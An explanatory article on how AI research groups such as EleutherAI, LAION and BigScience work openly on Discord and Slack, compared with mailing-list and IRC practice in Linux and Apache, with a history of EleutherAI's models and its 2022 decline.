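# Discord and Slack servers as open venues for collaborative AI research

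## What Discord and Slack are and why AI researchers gathered there

Discord and Slack are chat platforms where groups exchange written messages in a shared online space and can also hold voice and video calls. Since 2020, some research on artificial intelligence (AI) has taken place in such spaces, where strangers can watch. The best-known example is EleutherAI, which formed on Discord in July 2020 to build a freely available counterpart to GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had announced that spring but not released. University and company laboratories normally keep their daily discussions private, and outsiders see only the resulting paper. On EleutherAI's server, a stranger can read discussions as they happen, including those about failed experiments, and offer to help. Other groups adopted some of these practices but not others, and the differences between groups depend partly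 on how the platforms work.

### How a chat server works

A community's space is called a *server* on Discord and a *workspace* on Slack. Discord hosts all its servers, so a community doesn't need to run its own machine, and anyone can set up a server in a few minutes for free. Each server is divided into *channels*, named streams of messages that usually each cover one topic or project. Discord has text channels for writing and voice channels for talking. Members can see who is in a voice channel and join with a click, without calling anyone. Slack workspaces have the same basic layout.

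A busy channel soon carries several conversations at once. Members can move one of them into a *thread*, which is attached to a message and keeps the replies out of the main channel. Discord describes threads to developers as temporary sub-channels. Who can see a thread matters for research groups. Everyone who can view a channel can view its public threads, but only invited members and moderators can view a private thread, and other members see no sign that it exists. Discord removes a thread from the active list after a period without messages. The company calls this archiving, but it doesn't save a copy outside the platform, and a new message normally makes the thread active again.

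Server owners control what members can do through *roles*, labels that carry permissions. A role can let its holders see a hidden channel or delete other people's messages. Rumie's *Learn to navigate Discord in 6 minutes* explains that on some servers, members pick their own roles by reacting to a designated message, and anyone can then alert all of a role's holders by tagging it. A project lead can use this to reach everyone who signed up for a topic without notifying the rest of the server.

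People usually join a server through an invitation link. Discord lets owners create links that expire after a set time or number of uses, and links that never expire. An owner can send the link privately to a few friends or post it on a public web page, where anyone who finds it can join. Owners of large servers can also list them in Discord's directory, so that newcomers don't need a link, or require applicants to fill in a form.

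Discord members can search a server's messages back to its first day and filter them by author, channel, date or type of attachment. Slack's built-in search has similar filters. Once they join, newcomers can therefore check whether somebody has already tried their idea. Most servers also have bots, which are programs that post messages, answer commands or help the moderators. Outside programs can also post to a channel or thread, for instance to report the progress of a training run.

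### Where the two platforms differ

Discord began in 2015 as a service for people who play video games, and by December 2025 it had more than 200 million monthly users, according to Storyboard18's *Discord files confidentially for IPO* (2026). Slack calls its product a tool for business and expects employers to set the standards of behaviour on it.

Slack and Discord have different rules for joining. Slack administrators can open a workspace to everyone with an e-mail address at an approved domain (Slack, *Manage how people join your workspace*), which suits a company or university but is of little use to volunteers who share no institution. Everyone else needs an invitation. By default any full member can send one, though administrators can require approval for each. Discord's terms of service (2025) leave the entry rules to each server's owners and administrators. Discord itself requires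 only an account, a date of birth, and a minimum age of 13, or higher where national law requires it.

Cost matters to a group without a budget, and Discord is free for basic use and keeps messages until somebody deletes them. Slack's free plan hides messages after 90 days and allows at most ten added apps, according to Slack's *Usage limits for free workspaces*. Eligible non-profits get a paid plan free or at a discount, according to Slack's *Updates to message and file history on free workspaces*. A registered charity may therefore avoid these limits, but a loose collection of hobbyists has no such status.

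The platforms also differ in who controls what members have written. A Slack workspace has a Primary Owner, a single account holder who controls all its data. On the free plan, owners and administrators can export public channels but generally not private ones. Discord has no equivalent role. Members keep the rights to their messages and grant the company a licence to use them. They can delete their messages one by one, and anyone with the right permissions can delete a channel or the whole server. Discord's terms of service forbid scraping, or automated copying, without the company's written consent. Someone writing the history of a public research channel may therefore read all of it but needs that consent to scrape it in bulk.

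### Four meanings of "open"

A research group that calls its server open may mean any of four things:

- anyone may join;
- any member may read the channels in which project work happens;
- anyone may contribute to that work;
- anyone may read the discussion without an account, and so come across it through an ordinary search engine.

A group can grant one of these and withhold another. None of them concerns the finished product, since a group that works in private can still give away its model or data.

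In an appendix to *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) compared their group with three others. They wrote that anyone could join EleutherAI's Discord server and immediately read every channel except a few for administration and moderation. They call this convention *public by default*, meaning that project discussion happens where everybody can see it unless there is a reason to hide it. EleutherAI also had no formal membership, so anyone who turned up and did some work was a participant.

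LAION, a non-profit that publishes very large collections of captioned images for training models, also had a public Discord server. But according to the appendix, its members used private threads extensively and kept a substantial amount of the research on a second, private server until it was ready to show. BigScience, the collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM in 2022, worked in an invite-only Slack workspace, where organisers had to admit each person. Phang and colleagues treated ML Collective, a group that trains researchers and introduces them to one another, as more of a hub than a laboratory.

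Organizers of courses and research camps in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI, commonly open a Slack workspace for the people they have selected. BlueDot Impact, which runs such courses, is typical. Its workspace is invite-only, for participants and facilitators, according to *In-person AI safety communities*, an Alignment Ecosystem Development directory that also covers online groups.

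| Group | Anyone may join | Any member may read project channels | Anyone may contribute | Anyone may read without an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI (Discord, 2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| LAION (Discord, 2022) | Yes, the public server | In part; some work sat in private threads and a private server | In the public part | No |
| BigScience (Slack, 2022) | No | Phang and colleagues do not say | Only people whom the organisers admitted | No |
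| Program workspace such as BlueDot Impact's (Slack, 2026) | No | Depends on which channels the organisers make private | Only participants and facilitators | No |

The first three rows describe 2022 and rely on an account from interested parties. All five authors listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, and they wrote the appendix to defend their claim that EleutherAI was, to their knowledge, the only major laboratory doing its work mainly in public. They said they did not mean to dismiss the others, but they chose to compare groups by whether outsiders can read the working discussion, the measure on which EleutherAI does best. Ranking by number of contributors could well have given a different result.

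Phang and colleagues wrote that anyone in the world could observe EleutherAI's research and that nearly all of the discussion was publicly accessible and searchable. This was true for people who had registered with Discord and joined the server, but a web search would not normally have led to one of its channels. That may change, because Discord announced in *Making Content from Discoverable Servers Easier to Discover* that from 16 November 2026 people searching the web would find conversations from certain servers more easily, with administrators choosing which channels to expose. The plan covers Discoverable Servers, which have at least 1,000 members and whose administrators have chosen to list them in Discord's directory. It excludes private servers and direct messages. The administrators of a large AI server can thus choose to make it *web-indexed*, meaning that people outside the server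 can find and read its conversations.

### Why the practice began around 2020

GPT-3 prompted researchers to gather. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 but did not release it, and outsiders could only apply to use it over the internet on the company's terms. They could not inspect the model, retrain it or examine its training data. According to Phang and colleagues, the people who joined EleutherAI wanted a model of similar ability to be available for public use and study, and they wanted its dangers to be public too. Holding the discussion in public suited that aim, but the aim did not require it. BigScience and LAION also released what they made for free, but did much of the work in private.

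The group's make-up helps explain why it chose Discord. Its early members were mostly software engineers, machine-learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and few came from academic machine learning. They had no common employer to pay for a workspace and no shared e-mail domain that could be used to control who joined. Hobbyists who trained models in their spare time already had Discord servers, so a new project could start among people who were already using the app. Discord's association with games may also have helped. Phang and colleagues credit it in part for a lighthearted tone in which researchers felt freer to mention half-supported guesses and negative results, which seldom reach published papers. This is the impression of insiders, who offered no measurements for it.

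The COVID-19 pandemic is the third common explanation, but the evidence for it is thinner. The timing fits, since in July 2020 many people were at home and writing to colleagues they would otherwise have met in an office. But Phang and colleagues never mention the pandemic in their account of the group's origin. They describe a group that worked almost entirely in writing, with few video calls, so that members on opposite sides of the globe could answer each other hours apart. Members that scattered would have needed a similar arrangement even without a pandemic. The pandemic probably brought in more people with free time, and the closed model gave them a project.

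### The main servers in 2026

By spring 2026 there were many servers to choose from, at least in AI safety. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a volunteer group that works on Discord, maintains a directory of them on AISafety.com. The directory lists the AI Alignment Slack as the field's biggest real-time online community, with channels for general topics, specialisms and local groups. The site's home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, reports that the Slack has thousands of people and invites visitors to join. A Slack workspace can therefore be about as easy to join as a Discord server, and not every Discord server is open. The one for Cyborgism, a community interested in using combined human and AI systems to speed up safety research, is invite-only.

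A few of the listed servers exist specifically for research. Members of the Mech Interp Discord work together on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find out what computations a neural network performs, and hold regular project check-ins and reading groups. SLT & AI Safety is a Discord server for people building tools to detect abrupt changes in a model during training. Aether, an independent group that studies whether overseers can monitor AI agents through their written reasoning, has its own server, as do the participants in the research hackathons that Apart Research runs.

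Many other entries in the directory are for teaching, campaigning or local groups. Rob Miles's server grew up around his YouTube channel on AI safety. PauseAI and ControlAI campaign for limits on AI development, and dozens of university and national groups use Discord, Slack or WhatsApp to keep in touch between meetings. *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* put the number of in-person groups worldwide at more than 100 when the site added a map of them. The length of the directory is therefore a poor guide to how much research happens in chat. Its activity labels, which run from "very active" to "inactive", don't measure research output either, but they do show that some servers become inactive, such as the invite-only Alignment Ecosystem Slack for people building up the field.

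The directory lists EleutherAI as a very active "grassroots collective", but EleutherAI now presents itself as a non-profit research institute with 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It still operates mainly through its public Discord server, where it makes no strong distinction between employees and everyone else. However, it asks people who want to learn about AI research primarily to observe, which gives *lurkers*, members who read but seldom post, an official place. In 2022, Phang and colleagues described newcomers with hardly any background in computer science who were leading projects within weeks. Beginners today can join and read the project channels just as easily, but get less encouragement to post in them.

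## Mailing lists and IRC in open-source software

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and pass on. Long before Discord existed, people who seldom or never met were writing it together, mostly using mailing lists and Internet Relay Chat (IRC). A mailing list sends each e-mail to every subscriber, and public lists usually keep a copy on the web. IRC, which dates from 1988, carries short typed messages between people who are online at the same time. Phang and colleagues wrote that EleutherAI's way of working is similar in many ways to open-source development, and they gave Linux as an example of its success.

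### A change to the Linux kernel

Programmers propose changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by e-mailing their code to a public list as a *patch*. The kernel developer Uytterhoeven told a colleague that every patch must go to a public list for review, though he said someone might get away with skipping this for a trivial fix.

In August 2024, Joe Damato of Fastly and Martin Karsten of the University of Waterloo proposed a change to the way Linux receives network traffic. When data reaches a server, the network card can interrupt the processor each time, or a program can keep checking for new data. Interrupts slow down a busy server, and constant checking wastes power on a quiet one. Linux could already switch between the two, but as Corbet (2025) explains in *Smarter IRQ suspension in the networking stack*, it used the same timer to set how long to wait before turning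 interrupts back on in a quiet spell, which should be short, and how long a busy program could go without checking for data, which should be long. Damato and Karsten proposed a second timer for busy periods.

Damato posted a first draft in five parts at 12:57 UTC on 12 August and asked for comments. One developer replied to the fourth part within half an hour, and another joined in that afternoon. That evening Fomichev (2024) asked for a justification of the design. Karsten (2024), in *Suspend IRQs during preferred busy poll*, pointed to measurements in which a long timer caused delays under light load and a short one interfered with the program under heavy load. Fomichev then suggested letting programs set the timer separately for each queue of incoming data, an idea Damato had hinted at in his covering message. Karsten agreed that this would be better if someone did the groundwork, but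 defended the draft as it stood. The discussion, which anyone could read, took about eleven hours.

Damato and Karsten (2024) posted version 1 on 23 August, using the original kind of setting. In October they posted version 2, which gave each queue its own timer instead. In *Suspend IRQs during application busy periods*, Damato thanked readers of the list for their feedback. They posted seven more versions by 9 November, two of them only about two hours apart. Kernel etiquette discourages posting new versions so quickly. In January 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, told another patch author to slow down and usually wait at least a day between versions (greg k-h, 2026).

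Approval was also public. On 2 November, Samudrala (2024) replied to version 4 with a "Reviewed-by" line giving his name and Intel address. Damato and Karsten (2024) included that line in version 7 of the patch, along with others naming who had written it, tested it and, in Fomichev's case, acknowledged it. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, accepted version 9 on 11 November, and the bot patchwork-bot+netdevbpf (2024) announced this on the list with links to the accepted code.

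Kicinski kept the authors' full explanation in the permanent record, *Merge branch 'suspend-irqs-during-application-busy-periods'*, along with links to the first draft and versions 2 to 8. The record also includes their thanks to Peter Cai, who wrote the initial kernel patch, and to Mohammadamin Shafie, who tested several versions. A programmer who wonders years later why the second timer exists can follow the links back to Fomichev's questions.

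Contributors have to learn a lot before they can take part. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* opens with a warning that the process can be daunting for people who don't know "the system".

### Meetings on IRC

E-mail is a slow way for ten people to settle several small points, so many projects also hold scheduled meetings on IRC. *IRC vs IRL*, a guide to running these meetings, describes IRC as still a cornerstone of open-source projects despite the many newer chat tools. IRC keeps no history for people who are offline, so a project has to make its own record.

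Debian, Ubuntu and OpenStack have used a program called MeetBot to run and record IRC meetings. The chair types "#startmeeting", and the bot starts logging. "#topic" marks the next item on the agenda, "#agreed" records a decision, and "#action" records a task and who will do it. After "#endmeeting", the bot publishes the full log and short minutes, so people who missed the meeting can read the outcome without reading the whole log.

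Researchers can also use IRC logs when projects keep them. In *Studying the Use of Developer IRC Meetings in Open Source Projects*, Shihab, Jiang and Hassan (2009) examined logs of 167 meetings from two projects, GTK+, a library for building graphical programs, and Evolution, an e-mail program. The meetings were open to anyone interested. A typical GTK+ log gives the start time, the people present, every message and the end time.

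The researchers wrote a program to separate the messages and matched nicknames belonging to the same person. One participant had five, including "jrb_meet" and "jrb_sick". They then counted messages, listed the 50 most common words and sorted the meetings by hand according to how the chair ran them. To measure how steadily people took part, they compared each person's share of the messages in one year with their share in the next. On their scale, 1 means the shares did not change and 0 means nobody from the first year posted in the second.

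| | GTK+ | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Years studied | 2004–2008 | 2005, 2007, 2008 |
| Meetings | 105 | 62 |
| Messages | 17,192 | 9,448 |
| Participants | 127 | 91 |
| Messages from the most active fifth of participants | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| Year-to-year similarity, most active fifth | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Year-to-year similarity, everyone else | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Meetings that followed an agenda | 56.5% | 9.2% |
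| Meetings in which the chair asked for updates | 25.0% | 87.7% |
| Messages addressed to a particular person | 39.6% | 54.4% |

A small, stable group therefore did most of the talking in meetings that anyone could attend. In 2008, about 40% of the most active GTK+ participants were not on the project's official core team. Outsiders could evidently become regulars, although the study doesn't show how many tried and gave up.

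In the logged meetings, participants in both projects discussed bugs, patches and releases every year. They moved some discussions from IRC to the mailing list or the bug tracker, and brought others from the list to a meeting. In one GTK+ exchange, developers reluctant to travel to the United States used IRC instead of meeting in person.

Shihab and colleagues studied only two large projects, GTK+ and Evolution. Both regularly held and archived meetings, which most projects did not, and the researchers could not see private messages. The similarity scores for Evolution compare only one pair of years. The researchers wrote that IRC meetings were becoming more common, citing their earlier paper on GTK+, *On the use of Internet Relay Chat (IRC) meetings by developers* (2009). But by their own counts, GTK+ held 38 meetings in 2005, 8 in 2007 and 14 in 2008.

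Other researchers had studied everyday IRC channels and mailing lists rather than scheduled meetings. According to Shihab and colleagues' summary of this work, Gutwin, Penner and Schneider found that distributed developers kept track of one another mainly through IRC, internet radio and mailing lists. Cataldo and Herbsleb followed a commercial team spread over several sites, and there too a core group linked the sites and did most of the development. The group's members changed as the technical work changed.

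### Decisions count only on the list

Linux maintainers decide which changes to accept. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit with more than 300 open-source projects, expects its projects to decide by consensus, so everyone with a say has to see each proposal. Its members say, "If it didn't happen on the list, it didn't happen," meaning the project's mailing list. The saying appears as "Roy's mantra" in the slides for *No Jerks Allowed*, a talk about Apache's methods, presumably after Roy Fielding, a co-founder of the foundation.

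The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF community etiquette guidelines* allow contributors to work through a question in a live chat, but require them to bring the result back to the mailing list and give others at least 72 hours to comment. The foundation recognises only votes held on its official lists, and it says the usual 72-hour minimum is meant to let people in every time zone respond.

A rule that treats the result of a chat as a proposal lets people who missed the chat oppose it. Without this rule, the people who happen to be awake can settle a matter before anyone else hears of it. For example, a chat at a convenient time for developers in London takes place in the middle of the night in New Zealand, and a developer there who reads the log the next morning finds the question closed.

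Apache also kept decisions out of meetings to avoid delay. Delacretaz wrote in *Success at Apache* that volunteers have no manager or shared timetable and can almost never find an hour that suits everyone, so projects that had to meet to decide anything would move very slowly. He also valued the list archive because newcomers can learn from it how a project works, and members don't have to explain old decisions again. Where possible, he wanted each decision to have its own numbered entry in an issue tracker, because list discussions are often messy. The Apache Software Foundation rarely alters its list archives and warns contributors that what they send may remain public "for eternity".

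Under the Apache Software Foundation's *apache project maturity model*, projects make decisions by consensus, but one person can veto only a code change and has to give a technical reason.

Some people in other projects used lists and meetings differently. When a member of an OpenStack diversity working group told Stefano Maffulli that he should come to the meetings, he replied in *Diversity Workgroup APAC 2015-08-27* (Maffulli, 2015) that a list is much better for forming opinions and reaching consensus, and that live meetings are mostly useful for making the decision afterwards. He added that written discussion is easier than a phone call for people who are shy or not fluent in English. Apache would have wanted the decision made on the list too, but both approaches let people argue at their own pace.

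### The move to Slack and other chat platforms

The Apache rule depends on people reporting the results of live discussions back to the list, and many stopped doing so. In April 2023 the foundation's board noted evidence that the saying was "no longer anywhere near true" (Apache Software Foundation, *ASF practices in the context of tooling landscape developments*, 2023). Automated messages from GitHub were also flooding the lists. The minutes give no figures for how far practice had shifted, but the board had little reason to exaggerate a breach of its own rule.

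The Apache Software Foundation's *How to use mailing lists and other communication tools responsibly* recommends platforms such as Slack, Discord and Matrix for quick coordination, helping new contributors and getting to know people. However, it forbids making technical and policy decisions there, and asks members to post a summary of any substantive discussion to the mailing list.

The Apache Software Foundation acknowledged on a wiki page that many of its projects use Slack productively, although it doesn't control the service. Contributors disagreed on the same page about how projects should use such chat platforms. Jarek Potiuk, who works on the Apache project Airflow, argued that people in any group talk behind the scenes. He would openly allow these conversations but forbid making decisions in them. Volkan Yazici wanted each project to choose its own platform as long as it copied the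 messages to a central archive. Keith McKenna objected that any tool has to work for people with slow or unreliable connections, who live in parts of the United States as well as in poorer countries.

Some projects moved towards faster tools, but Apache Answer, a newer project, reported to the Apache Software Foundation that it was shifting most of its design discussion from GitHub to its mailing list, to follow the foundation's guidelines and be more transparent.

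EleutherAI's server keeps a lasting record, like a mailing list, but its conversations overlap, as they do on IRC. Phang and colleagues concede that having few discussion channels leads to cross-talk and chaotic discussions, though they believe it also spreads ideas between projects. They describe how members propose a project, recruit volunteers and obtain computing time, but don't mention a step like Apache's, where someone records the decision in a separate place and waits for objections. Newcomers can read all the messages but may still struggle to find out what the group decided.

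### Which parts of research work like software

Phang and colleagues argued that public work has built-in quality control, quoting Eric Raymond's book on Linux, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond meant that if enough people test a program and work on its code, somebody will notice each fault and somebody will see how to fix it.

The networking change gives the idea some support. Outsiders questioned the draft on its first day, and the accepted version had the separate timers that Fomichev had suggested. But there were few eyeballs. By version 7, the patch that introduced the new timer listed only its two authors, one reviewer and one acknowledgement. Open code can also go for years without the right person looking at it. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library, was in public code for about two years before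 researchers reported it in April 2014. The saying is best read as a claim about people who examine the work, and a server's membership count is a poor guide to how many do.

The same change contained a research claim, which people on the list handled differently from the code. Karsten had described the idea in a paper for SIGMETRICS, an academic conference on measuring computer performance, before he and Damato posted their draft. He said the code for the paper "ended up being a hack". Much of the discussion on the list was about turning the idea into something others could use and maintain.

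To show that the idea worked, the authors published benchmark results and the scripts that produced them. In one test, at a load of a million requests per second, the ordinary configuration handled about 907,000 and the new method handled nearly all. The authors cautioned that these figures were illustrative rather than scientific data from an isolated laboratory, and that absolute results shifted between versions. They didn't rerun the tests for version 9 because only the accompanying test code had changed. A reviewer could check the patch's logic by reading it, but had to either set up suitable machines to check its performance or trust the authors.

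AI research also combines code that others can inspect with results that are expensive to reproduce. Much of the code is like any other software. For example, EleutherAI's LM-Eval-Harness, a toolkit, runs language models through a wide range of tests. One volunteer can add a test, and another can run and correct it without touching the rest. Contributors can divide up data-cleaning scripts in the same way, and they can test changes to training code on a small model before anyone pays for a large one. Phang and colleagues' comparison fits this work well.

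A dataset is a harder case. Volunteers can each collect or clean one source, and anyone can check a sample for duplicates or garbled text. But they often can't tell how much a flaw matters until someone has trained a model on the data, and by then the flaw is one of many possible causes of the model's problems.

The comparison with open-source software fails for a large training run. A software maintainer who accepts a bad patch can usually remove it the same day, but a training run is a single long computation in which each step builds on the ones before it. If somebody in the channel spots a bug halfway through, the team can correct the code, but this doesn't remove the bug's effects from the training already done. The team then has to go back to an earlier saved copy, start again or accept the damage.

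Volunteers can't merge interpretations piece by piece as they do code. Ten fixes for different bugs can all improve a program, but if ten people offer different explanations of a model's behavior, most of the explanations have to be wrong or incomplete, and no automatic test will show which. Nor will a test show which question to study. Apache can demand a technical reason for a veto because a bad code change usually has a fault that someone can point to, but a researcher who thinks a project is asking the wrong question may have only an informed hunch.

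Open discussion can still help, because a stranger may know of an earlier experiment that failed or suggest a comparison the team overlooked. But confirming a claim about a trained model usually requires repeating the experiment, and far fewer people have the computers and time to do that than can read a channel.

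## EleutherAI: training language models on a public Discord server

### From a joke to a server

EleutherAI began in mid-2020 on TPU Podcast, a machine-learning Discord server that belonged to Shawn Presser. Connor Leahy, who had earlier tried to replicate OpenAI's GPT-2 as a personal project, had seen a paper that made training even larger models look almost possible, and he jokingly suggested on the server that they replicate GPT-3. Another member, posting as bmk, replied "this but unironically", as EleutherAI (2021) recalled in an account of its first year. Leahy told much the same story in an early 2021 VentureBeat article, *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*.

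Leahy already had some of the hardware. Since his GPT-2 project, a Google program for outside researchers had given him generous access to tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's machine-learning chips. The interested members soon filled Presser's channels with their plans, and in July 2020 Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded a separate server, LibreAI. They asked members for a better name and received some good suggestions but few votes, so the organisers chose EleutherAI, after the ancient Greek word for liberty. When announcing the name, Leahy also gave members a few days to save what they wanted from an unneeded channel before he deleted it.

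In *Episode 3*, an Open Source Initiative podcast interview, Leahy recalled that everyone was stuck at home during the pandemic and "bored to tears". EleutherAI's account of its first year also mentions the pandemic, so the evidence for the pandemic's role doesn't rest on the date alone.

The founders didn't expect to get very far. Leahy said that once they took the project seriously, they saw an opportunity. Building a large model is extremely expensive, but it only has to be done once, and experiments on the finished model cost far less. If EleutherAI could build one, academics and safety researchers with little money could study it.

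### The Pile

Leahy said that data, engineering and computing power go into a large model. Data was the easiest for volunteers to divide up. Members had no access to GPT-3's training text and disliked the quality of Common Crawl, a vast collection of scraped web pages that most developers relied on, so they decided to build their own collection, the Pile.

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources and presents 14 of them as new datasets. The text includes scientific papers, court opinions, computer code and logs from Ubuntu's IRC channels. The sources needed different treatment, so one person could work on patents while another worked on film subtitles. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found the server through a Reddit post and spent the next month scraping and processing data.

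Presser supplied Books3, about 101 GiB of books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the host had posted these books without their owners' authorisation. EleutherAI has since built an openly licensed corpus, the Common Pile. According to Leahy, an anonymous person known as The Archivist hosted EleutherAI's datasets and models, including the original Pile, whenever members asked.

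Google's program provided computing power to evaluate the Pile, and OpenAI gave the authors credits to test GPT-3 on it. The preprint went online on January 1, 2021 with 12 named authors, although EleutherAI itself refers to "many, many contributors".

### GPT-Neo and GPT-J

Other members meanwhile wrote the code for GPT-Neo, the group's first language model. They had to use Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure library they hated, to split a large model across many TPUs. The channel messages that EleutherAI later reprinted are mostly complaints. Black found that two functions with nearly the same name did different things, and bmk found that a program stopped crashing when it loaded one library before the rest. Anyone on the server could try the early models in the #the-faraday-cage channel, and people mostly did so to laugh at how bad the models were.

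The group trained two models on the Pile, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion. Members considered the small models practice and left them on their hard drives until 21 March 2021, when Black announced their release to the whole server. The named authors were Black, Gao, Phil Wang, Leahy and Stella Biderman, who later led EleutherAI. They hadn't expected much interest, but journalists wrote about the models, and by July people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

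EleutherAI still wanted a model of GPT-3's size. According to VentureBeat, the team had concluded that Google's TPUs could not train one in under two years. CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out graphics processors (GPUs), approached the team. Biderman announced the terms on the server the day after the Pile appeared. CoreWeave would provide the GPUs, and in return EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", make a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the model's *weights*, the final values of its parameters.

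Neither side paid the other, but CoreWeave also stood to benefit from the deal. VentureBeat reported that the company wanted an open model for its customers, and Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that EleutherAI members helped it test and debug its hardware.

In the message, Biderman invited everyone to join the new project through the #gpt-neo channel or the public code repository. The members started GPT-NeoX, a new codebase for GPUs. While they waited for the GPUs, Ben Wang wrote a simpler program for the spare TPUs and used it to train GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its two named authors are Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki. In June 2021 Wang told the whole server that the model performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest in size.

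### From an idea to an announcement

By 2022 projects on the server had a recognisable path, which Phang and colleagues set out. In outline:

1. A member raises an idea in a general discussion channel. A new paper, an announcement elsewhere or a question left over from another project usually prompts it.
2. The member runs the first experiments, often alone.
3. If the idea gathers interest, the member recruits volunteers.
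4. Once the project has a clear scope, the team asks for time on the GPUs or clusters that EleutherAI shares among its projects.
5. The team may open a channel for more technical discussion.
6. When the work is finished, the team announces it to the whole server.

A member can start work on an idea without a committee's approval. If the idea is weak, they can drop it after a weekend, and the rest of the group loses nothing. Shared computing power is scarcer, so a project first has to compete with others when it requests some. Phang and colleagues don't explain who decides between competing requests.

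Members outside a project also read its channel, like an informal newsletter, and some then offer to fix a problem or lend equipment. For example, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide began replicating AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on the day Biderman announced the CoreWeave deal. Their #alphafold channel attracted biologists and chemists as well as programmers, and by June 2021 the group was large enough to move to its own server. Other teams opened their channels later in the work. GPT-J got its #gpt-j channel only when Ben Wang announced the finished model and needed somewhere to answer questions.

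Because members wrote to each other rather than calling, people in distant time zones could work on the same problem. A volunteer in California could post an error message before bed, and one in India could try a fix and post the result before the first woke up. A newcomer who hit the same error a month later could find the answer by searching. Writing also suited people with jobs who could give the project only an occasional hour. The group still held a few regular voice sessions for reading groups, discussions of AI alignment and casual conversation.

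Members could join a project without commitment and leave just as easily. Phang and colleagues report that some lost interest over time and others delivered their share of the work late or never. A manager usually finds out when an employee stops working, but in a volunteer project the others can wait weeks for code from someone who has stopped writing it.

### The GPT-NeoX-20B run

In early 2021 Leahy and his colleagues hoped to deliver a model similar to GPT-3 as soon as August. By July they had code that could handle a model of that size, but a worldwide GPU shortage had delayed CoreWeave's cluster. Members kept asking for a date. Leahy replied on the server that the date moved back a week every time somebody asked, and reminded them that everyone on the team had a day job.

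When the cluster was nearly ready, the first tests went badly. The machines used InfiniBand, a fast type of network that the team hadn't worked with before, and they needed two weeks of trial and error to set it up properly. Wes Brown, who knew high-performance networks from earlier work, came in to help. The final system had 12 servers with eight GPUs each. Nobody objected after the last checks, and the team started the run.

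A training program regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the partly trained model. Most teams keep only some of these, but EleutherAI wanted all of them for later research and had overlooked how much storage they would need. After much discussion, the team decided not to disturb the run and to move old checkpoints to slower storage by hand. More than once they forgot, the disk filled up, and the run crashed, leaving them to repair the damage. A laboratory with paid staff could have scheduled people to do this job. EleutherAI later offered the checkpoints to anyone who asked, but it had received no serious requests by the time it wrote its second retrospective, around the end of 2022.

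The training program sent its measurements to Weights & Biases, a website for tracking such runs. As a small experiment on its audience, the team left the page public without telling anyone. As far as EleutherAI could tell, the first outsider to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom everyone there ignored. Hardly anyone looked at the page until other 4chan users rediscovered it more than a week later, on 18 November 2021, and people then began asking about the model.

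Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) reported in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that an oversight in the code had made one part of the model differ from the intended design. Even though the project was open, nobody noticed until the training run was too far along to restart. Small experiments later suggested that the difference did no harm.

The team planned to release the model at the end of 2021, on the Pile's first anniversary. But the model was still improving after one full pass through the Pile, so the team started a second and stopped in late January. Black then told the whole server that the weights would follow in a week, on 9 February 2022. The deadline caused a rush of testing and writing, and Black joked in a channel that the team had built a system of incredible complexity, but "4 of us combined can't sort a list of strings". EleutherAI normally avoided deadlines, but the team met this one.

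In its rushed announcement, EleutherAI mistakenly stated that its model did worse on standard tests than FairSeq 13B, a smaller model from Facebook's researchers. An error in the code that merged the files of EleutherAI's model had lowered its scores. When Black and colleagues retested the original files, their model did better than FairSeq 13B on 22 of 32 evaluations and worse on four. EleutherAI still received questions from people who remembered the first version, because it had posted its early findings in public and many readers evidently missed the correction.

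Members could now download a model of 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. EleutherAI believed this was the largest freely available language model at the time.

### The slump of 2022

Activity on the server fell after the release, which should have brought in more people and projects. Between April and July 2022, members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

The main reason was that its leaders had found jobs. Leahy and Black left to build Conjecture, an AI safety company launched in March. Gao and Ben Wang joined OpenAI, though Gao kept taking part in alignment discussions on the server. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of the members who knew how to train text-to-image models. Stability let them publish their work, but their discussions gradually moved elsewhere. Louis Castricato, who had found a single Discord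 channel too small for his research, set up CarperAI to train models on human preferences. By mid-2022, Biderman was heavily involved in BigScience.

People came to the server to be near active research, so when projects moved away, people followed, and those who remained had less reason to stay. EleutherAI itself led very little new work in these months. The main exception was a paper on VQGAN-CLIP, an image-generation method that members had developed in spring 2021 and many people were already using.

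The departures partly reflected the server's success, since it had trained people well enough for well-funded employers to want them. Some of the new groups also worked in the open. CarperAI grew to 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers within eight months. But the people who stayed had fewer experienced colleagues, and newcomers found fewer projects to join.

The second retrospective compares running EleutherAI to herding very clever and easily distracted cats. Leahy and Biderman drew their conclusions separately. Leahy concluded that people won't do boring work they don't want to do unless somebody pays them. He wanted a more structured organisation for hard problems, and built it as a company outside the server.

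Biderman came to agree that EleutherAI was too chaotic, but she thought the labour market was a bigger problem. The group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. She decided against joining any of the language-model companies that had made her offers, and spent the summer planning how to keep EleutherAI going.

Boredom helps explain the forgotten checkpoints and the late work, but not why Gao, Wang and the image researchers left, since they went on doing similar research elsewhere for a salary.

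### Public projects and paid staff

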